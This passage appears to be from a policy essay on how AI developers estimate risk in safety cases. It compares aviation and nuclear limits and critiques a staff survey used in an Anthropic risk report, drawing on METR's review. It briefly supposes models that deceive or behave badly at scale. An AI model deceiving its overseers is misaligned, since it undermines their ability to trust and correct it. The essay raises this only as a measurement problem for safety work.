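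*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how to estimate the probability of each claim in a safety case, given the evidence for it. One claim in its example is that the developer will take the system offline within a day of the main safety claim becoming false. Software tests can't settle this because it depends on whether executives would accept the cost, so somebody has to forecast it. The paper proposes a variation on Delphi for this and recommends language models as the experts, partly because the organiser can use a setting called temperature to adjust how much their answers vary.

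Being able to adjust the spread of answers is an odd advantage. On a human panel, the spread gives some idea of how uncertain the experts are. If the organiser can widen or narrow it by changing a setting, it shows very little about how likely the executives are to act.

Combining the claims is also difficult. If an argument needs ten independent claims and experts are 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. To be 99% sure of the whole argument, they would need to be about 99.9% sure of every claim, and few experts could justify that for a promise about executives. A system can be safe even if part of the argument for it is wrong, so this doesn't mean a 40% chance of disaster. But a safety case built on ordinary expert confidence can't show that a risk is as low as one in a million.

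### The comparison with aircraft and reactors

Aviation regulators do set limits that low. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers work from the failure records of individual parts and add backup systems.

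Nuclear regulators do something similar and rely more on expert judgement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have run for a combined 20,000 years or so, and five of them melted down in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 4,000 years. The comparison is rough, since many of those reactors were old designs outside American control, but it shows that experience can eventually test the estimates.

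AI lacks most of what makes these limits workable. A valve does the same job for decades, but a new model may have abilities that the previous one lacked. Nobody has failure rates for the properties of a model that matter most, such as its tendency to deceive. Attackers also look for whatever weaknesses remain, so failures don't come only from chance or wear. One airliner can crash without endangering the others, but a model that behaves badly may be running in millions of copies. An AI regulator that adopted the limit of one in a billion would have no way to check whether a model met it.

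Aviation's safety institutions would be easier to copy for AI than its numerical risk estimates. An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has approved its design, and investigators publish what they learn from crashes. These safeguards can still fail, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The regulator left much of the certification work to Boeing's employees, and Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in a new flight-control program. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

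### Who asks, who answers and who gains

An AI company that estimates its own risks has a similar conflict of interest. A low estimate lets it release a model sooner, spend less on safeguards and reassure customers. This can affect the result even if nobody lies, because the company also chooses the experts and the questions, and decides what to do with unwelcome answers.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how Anthropic judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, which might speed up AI development dangerously. The model had done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the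 tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

Sixteen people could therefore choose the most reassuring answer while believing that the chance was 40%. METR recommends adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people write any percentage. It also found that staff learned from the survey's title and opening that the company would use it to rule out a higher level of danger. METR found too that the survey had a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

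Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never given a direct answer to the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure. But following up only the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring. If some of the reassuring answers also came from misunderstandings, nobody would have found out. Anthropic could have avoided this by questioning a random selection of the 16.

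METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. It didn't think the evidence in Anthropic's report was enough to show this. Anthropic deserves some credit for sharing the survey and letting METR publish the criticism, but it could have vetoed the review. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive details.

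Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is set up to have no financial stake in the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. OpenAI's proposal relies more on managers. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that several senior people would review each safety case and that any of them could stop the training run. Responsibility for the safety case would also count in managers' performance reviews. A veto makes it harder to ignore one worried reviewer, but all the reviewers would still work for a company that gains from continuing the run.

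People outside the companies have interests too. A high estimate may bring a campaign group or a safety researcher more money and attention, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment. Taking estimates from a company's fiercest critics instead of its staff would therefore replace one bias with another.

A regulator could choose the experts by lot, as pollution auditors in Gujarat were, from a list of qualified people that includes some nominated by companies and some by critics. The experts would send their answers straight to the regulator, which would publish them all anonymously, along with any changes made after discussion. The companies would still control access to the models, so the panel would also need a legal right to see the test results.
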